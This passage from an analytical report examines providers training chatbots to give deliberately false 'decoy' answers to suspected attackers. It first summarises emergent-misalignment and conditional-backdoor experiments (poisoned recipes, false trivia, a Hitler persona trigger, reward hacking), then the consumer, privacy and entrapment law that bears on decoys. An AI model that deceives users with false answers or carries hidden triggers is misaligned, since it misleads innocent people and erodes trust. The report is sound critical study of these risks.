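Teaching the main model to give some users false answers might also change how it treats everyone else. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found a related effect, which they called *emergent misalignment*. After they trained models to write insecure code without warning the user, the models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the Qwen programming models.

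In a control experiment, the users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class, and the models did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggested that this was because the answers no longer implied bad intentions. A provider might hope that decoys would be similarly safe, since they are meant to protect people.

A later paper, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), retested the version with legitimate purposes and found a less reassuring result. GPT-4.1 still behaved well on ordinary questions, but it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question came with a note like those in the training data, about preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time.

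Another of their experiments has much the same structure as decoy training. They trained models on recipes in which every fish dish contained a deliberately poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. When a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions and lost no accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the researchers asked how to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry", and 8.7% were when the user complained of being bored on a fishing trip. The model had learned to give misaligned answers on subjects that resembled the poisonous part of its training, even if nobody mentioned a recipe.

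A model trained to deceive suspected attackers would learn a similar division, with suspicious requests in place of fish. If the same thing happened, the model might treat people who sounded like attackers worse than the provider intended. It might give the locked-out owner a harmless decoy about two-factor authentication, then dangerous advice about something else.

Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on obviously false answers to trivia questions. Each example included an instruction to answer trivia incorrectly but handle everything else "truthfully and helpfully". After training, they gave GPT-4.1 the same instruction and asked it questions unrelated to trivia. Its answers were misaligned 11.6% of the time if it had trained on false answers it wrote itself, and 21.6% of the time if another model had written them. When the instruction was worded differently, training on its own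 answers eliminated the misalignment.

DeepSeek-V3.1 also gave fewer misaligned answers when its training examples showed it reasoning about why it should give a false answer. The rate fell from 18.4% without this reasoning to 3.1% with it. A provider that trained a model to write decoys might reduce the risk by including an explanation in each example, but these experiments give no reason to expect the risk to disappear.

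It can also be hard to predict what will trigger the bad behavior. In one experiment, 90 of about 3,100 training examples contained answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, and every example came with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. With that instruction, the trained models nearly always gave their name as Hitler. Some did so even when told never to adopt an unexpected character. Similarly, a model trained to give decoy answers might give one to an innocent user who uses a phrase common in its training examples, even if the user is saying that they aren't trying to break any rules.

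These results may not apply directly to decoys. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on small sets of examples, whereas a company would mix decoys into much larger and more varied training. None of their models learned to deceive people who were trying to cause harm, and such deception may seem less malicious than harming an innocent person. Most of the misalignment rates were also low outside contexts that resembled the training. However, they cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues that used a more realistic training process, in which models became misaligned after learning to cheat on tasks. Further safety training removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but as much as 70% of it remained on some tests where the models worked as agents.

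Simko and colleagues' training gave their models little encouragement to deceive, because it still favored refusals over decoys. In most tests the models were no less truthful on harmless questions, but the model trained on poisonous fish recipes passed such a test too. A better check would be to phrase harmless questions like jailbreaks, and compare a model trained on decoys with one trained only to refuse the same requests. If the model trained on decoys gave more harmful or dishonest answers, the decoy training would be the likely cause.

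This risk is smaller if a separate model writes the decoys from instructions alone, as in ProAct, because the main model never trains on them. But a provider that uses customers' conversations to train its next model could accidentally train it on the decoys. Dubiński and colleagues found some misalignment in models when only 5% of the training examples contained insecure code. The provider would therefore need to record which replies were decoys and remove them from the training data.

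## Consumer protection, privacy and entrapment law

In consumer law, a clause that customers are unlikely to notice gives a company little protection, which roughly parallels Korsgaard's view that terms of service can't make a false answer honest. No court decision or official guidance seems to deal directly with decoy answers from a chatbot provider, so lawyers would have to apply rules written for advertising, personal data and police work.

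### The American test for deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC (2016) calls a representation, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it would probably affect their decisions about the product.

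The test comes from a 1983 FTC policy statement, whose examples include bait-and-switch sales and failure to perform promised services. A customer who pays for one model and is secretly given a weakened one has a similar complaint.

The closest thing to guidance is the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft open for comment until July 31. The FTC doesn't appear to have issued a final version, and PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) points out that the draft creates no new legal duties. When it announced the draft, the FTC (2026) said it was targeting companies that distort a model's answers for undisclosed ideological reasons, which is not the purpose of decoys.

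However, the draft's reasoning is broader than its target. The FTC considers it likely that companies deceive users when they steer answers "toward unexpected objectives" without adequate disclosure, according to a passage in Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*. The draft exempts ordinary errors caused by the technology's limits. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the FTC is concerned that customers may rely on answers that are worse by design, which fairly describes silent degradation.

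Spencer Fane's summary, *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), reports that blocking illegal content and preventing cyberattacks raise no issue for the FTC. That should protect refusals, but it less clearly protects decoys sent for the same purpose, because the provider could have blocked the request without telling the customer anything false.

The outcome of the test depends mostly on what the provider has disclosed. A visible fallback is the easiest case because the customer learns about the weaker model when it answers. A provider that announced only a general policy of sending false answers to some suspected attackers would be in a weaker legal position. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that a disclosure has to be prominent and persistent enough to change what customers expect. Few people expect a chatbot to give them a false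 answer on purpose, so the notice would have to be hard to miss. A paragraph on page 13 of a system card, where Anthropic disclosed its limit on Fable 5, probably wouldn't be enough.

A vague clause in the terms of service does even less, because a reasonable customer wouldn't read Anthropic's clause about modifying outputs as a warning that an answer might be invented. Even an explicit warning there might fail, because the draft says a disclosure "buried in terms of service" may not cure a misleading overall impression.

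The legal case is strongest against a company that gives decoy answers secretly. AI companies advertise their models as accurate, and the draft cites a figure that more than 90% of users don't check the answers. A decoy would mislead those users. The practice would also be material, because a customer who knew about it might check the answers or buy from someone else. If the company had promised in writing not to alter answers covertly, as Anthropic did for Opus 5.5, the FTC could point to a false statement instead of an omission.

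A good motive is no defense to a charge of deception, but it could matter if the FTC instead charged that giving decoy answers is unfair. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. A provider could argue that decoys prevent attacks, but the FTC could reply that refusals prevent most of the same attacks without misleading a parent who asks about a poison.

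Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) argue in *Comments of TechFreedom* that the First Amendment bars the FTC from policing most chatbot answers for accuracy because they are noncommercial speech. They cite *FTC v. Agora Financial* (2021), in which a court declined to judge medical claims inside a book but found two claims in the book's advertisements misleading. By that logic, the FTC would have a stronger case against a provider's promises about its model than against the content of a decoy.

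Szóka and colleagues accept that product advice may be deceptive if a hidden financial interest shapes it. A secret limit meant to hold back a provider's competitors might therefore be easier to challenge than a decoy meant to stop a biological attack.

### The FTC's investigation of AI companies

The FTC opened an investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, linked it to previously undisclosed security incidents at the companies. An FTC spokesperson later confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed both companies about possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). None of the news reports connects the investigation with decoys or silent degradation.

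Each demand runs to more than 50 pages, according to an unnamed source cited in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The incidents that caused the alarm include unreleased models hacking websites or acting deceptively in tests, which differs from a company deceiving its users. On October 26, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

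A request for documents about safeguards could turn up a hidden one, if a company had one, but that is speculation.

### European consumer law and the AI Act

Several EU laws bear on these defenses, and they cover hidden marks and false answers very unevenly.

| Law | In application since | Hidden tag | Decoy or silent degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | December 2007 | Only if knowing about it would affect a consumer's decision | Covered if the provider conceals it from consumers |
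| Digital Content Directive | January 2022 | Rarely relevant | Covered if the service is worse than a consumer can reasonably expect |
| AI Act, Article 5 | February 2025 | Not covered | Covered only if significant harm is likely |
| AI Act, Article 50 | August 2026 | Requires a mark of AI origin, but not of the user's identity | Not covered |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | May 2018 | Covered if the provider can link the tag to a person | Covers the flagging of the user, but sets no general standard for answers |

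Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a company makes a misleading omission if it leaves out material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, and the omission is likely to change that decision. The rule still applies after the sale, for example when a consumer decides whether to keep a subscription.

Secrecy plainly creates an omission, which a clear notice avoids. The directive also treats information given in an "unclear, unintelligible, ambiguous or untimely manner" as an omission, so a clause about "modifying" outputs could count as one. But the directive protects only people acting outside their trade or profession, so it would cover the locked-out account owner and not a security tester at work.

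The Digital Content Directive also gives consumers a claim under their contract. A digital service must have the quality and performance that people can reasonably expect. A provider can depart from this standard only if it specifically told the consumer about the departure when they made the contract, and the consumer expressly and separately accepted it. Ticking a box to accept all the terms wouldn't be enough. A consumer who could prove silent degradation might be able to have the fault corrected, get a lower price or end the contract. Most people would expect a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, so an ordinary refusal would rarely count as a fault.

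The transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act mainly concern whether people know they are dealing with AI. Providers must make sure users know they are talking to a machine, unless it is obvious, and must mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Companies that publish deepfakes, or AI-written text on matters of public interest, must also disclose this, with exceptions. These duties have applied since August 2, 2026, but providers of systems already on the market by then had until December 2 to comply with the marking duty, under changes that EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026.

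A watermark that shows only that a model wrote the text can satisfy the marking duty in Article 50 of the EU AI Act. The article doesn't require a mark that identifies the user, and it doesn't allow a provider to add one that data-protection law forbids. It also doesn't require the text to be true, so a decoy answer can fully comply if the user knows that a chatbot wrote it and software can confirm this, even though neither fact reveals that the answer is false.

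Article 5 is more relevant to decoys. It prohibits AI systems that use purposefully deceptive techniques to distort someone's behavior, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. False steps for recovering an account would seldom cause that much harm, but a false answer to a parent whose child has been poisoned could. The provider might argue that it meant the decoy for poisoners and gave it to the parent by mistake, but this argument might not succeed because the prohibition covers a technique's effect as well as its objective.

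### Profiling users and tracing tags

The GDPR applies even before the user receives an answer, because scoring a person's conversations to predict whether they are an attacker is *profiling*, which the regulation defines as automated processing that evaluates personal characteristics such as behavior or reliability. The company needs a legal basis for this, most likely its "legitimate interest" in security. The GDPR recognizes that interest, but the processing must be necessary and the user's rights must not outweigh it. A company can fairly easily defend a classifier that blocks dangerous replies, but would have more trouble defending a bait question that creates new evidence about someone who has done nothing wrong.

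Article 22 adds a stricter rule for decisions that software makes alone. People generally have a right not to be subject to such decisions if they have legal or similarly significant effects. The rule has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on explicit consent. When the exception is for a contract or consent, the person must be able to get human intervention and contest the result, which they can't do in practice if they don't know about the decision.

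One useless answer about a computer game probably isn't significant enough for Article 22, but closing the account of someone who needs it for work might be. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can be an automated decision when a bank relies heavily on the score. If a provider sent risk scores to the companies using its model, and they relied heavily on those scores to cut people off, the provider might therefore be responsible for the decision.

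People also have a right to see the data a company holds about them, normally within a month. This would probably include a flag on their account and a record of how they answered a bait question. If Article 22 applies, they can also ask for meaningful information about the logic of the decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court held that a company can't refuse to explain a decision just by citing trade secrets, though an authority or court may weigh the secrets against the person's rights. Governments can restrict these rights by law to help prevent crime, but a company can't create its own exemption. A wrongly flagged user might therefore discover a decoy through an access request.

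Similar limits apply to tags that identify accounts. A tag is personal data for a provider that can match it to a customer, even if it means nothing to other readers. The provider must tell users what it uses the data for, collect no more than it needs and delete the data when that need ends. Keeping a separate key for each account forever, in case it proves useful, would be hard to justify if a shared mark or a shorter retention period would do. The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, which matters when a decoder misreads a tag and the provider identifies the wrong customer.

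Records of suspected crimes may need extra protection. Article 10 of the GDPR restricts the processing of data about criminal convictions and offenses, but how far this covers a private company's suspicions depends partly on national law. A label such as "possible fraudster" is riskier for a provider to store than a note that a classifier blocked a reply.

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. California's rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, cover areas such as lending, housing and employment, and don't apply to which answer a chatbot gives.

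### When bait is entrapment

Entrapment is a defense in a criminal trial. In US federal courts, the defendant first has to show that the government induced the crime, which requires something more than offering an opportunity, such as pressure or repeated appeals. The prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant was already disposed to commit the crime. Courts in some states consider instead whether the police behaved in a way that would tempt a normally law-abiding person.

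In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), government agencies spent 26 months writing to a Nebraska farmer under the names of invented organizations before he ordered illegal sexual material. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the prosecution had not proved that he was disposed to break the law before the government first approached him. A long series of increasingly tempting bait questions could raise the same doubt about whether a chatbot user was already disposed to break the law.

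The entrapment defense generally requires that the government did the tempting. In *United States v. Manzella* (1986), a federal appeals court rejected private entrapment as a defense. If a company wrote its own bait and only later reported a user, the user usually could not rely on entrapment, however unfair the bait was.

A provider's conduct may count as the government's if the police take part. In *Sherman v. United States* (1958), an informer had repeatedly pressed a recovering addict to supply him with drugs, and the Supreme Court treated the informer's conduct as the government's. A provider that kept an account open at a detective's request and asked the questions the detective wanted would be in a similar position. Sending occasional tips to the police wouldn't normally make a company their agent, but a standing program designed with them might.

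English law reaches similar results in a different way. Courts can stop a prosecution because of entrapment, but entrapment is not a defense. In *Looseley* (2001), the House of Lords held that the main question is whether the police did more than offer an ordinary opportunity to commit the crime. English courts are more tolerant of entrapment by private individuals. One upheld the conviction of John Shannon, an actor who had supplied drugs to a journalist posing as a sheikh. Judges can still exclude evidence that would make the trial unfair.

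### What bait evidence is worth

Even when bait isn't entrapment, a user's reply to it can be poor evidence of a crime. Asking a chatbot how to get past two-factor authentication isn't normally a crime, and neither is answering its follow-up question. To prove an attempted crime in the US, prosecutors usually have to show that the defendant intended to commit it and took a substantial step toward doing so. A reply to bait may help to show intent, but prosecutors would still need other evidence of a substantial step, such as a login to someone else's account.

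The defense would also want to see the whole conversation, because a reply like "Yes, show me that one" means little without the question that prompted it. The provider might have to produce the bait model's instructions, its error rate and the records of how it chose the question. An expert witness would struggle to explain how much a reply proves, because the rate at which innocent people take the bait is still unknown. In the earlier invented example, 36% of those who took the bait were attackers. That wouldn't meet even the ordinary civil standard, which requires a claim to be more likely true than not.

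The prosecution has to prove who was typing, since several people may share an account or someone may have stolen it. Investigators would need payment records, devices or other evidence to connect the messages to a person.

Evidence from bait is more useful as a lead than as proof. US constitutional limits on searches don't apply to a company acting on its own, so police can often use what the company found to seek a warrant. If the company was acting for the police, a court may ask whether the police needed a warrant before the user was questioned. Privacy law may also limit what the company can hand over without a court order, although it usually makes exceptions for emergencies that threaten someone's life.

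A person who follows a decoy recipe for a poison, believing it to be real, may still be guilty of an attempt, because US courts generally don't excuse a defendant whose plan failed for reasons they didn't know about. Following the recipe would also be much stronger evidence against them than asking for it. But the provider would be relying on the recipe being harmless and on someone noticing what the person was doing with it.
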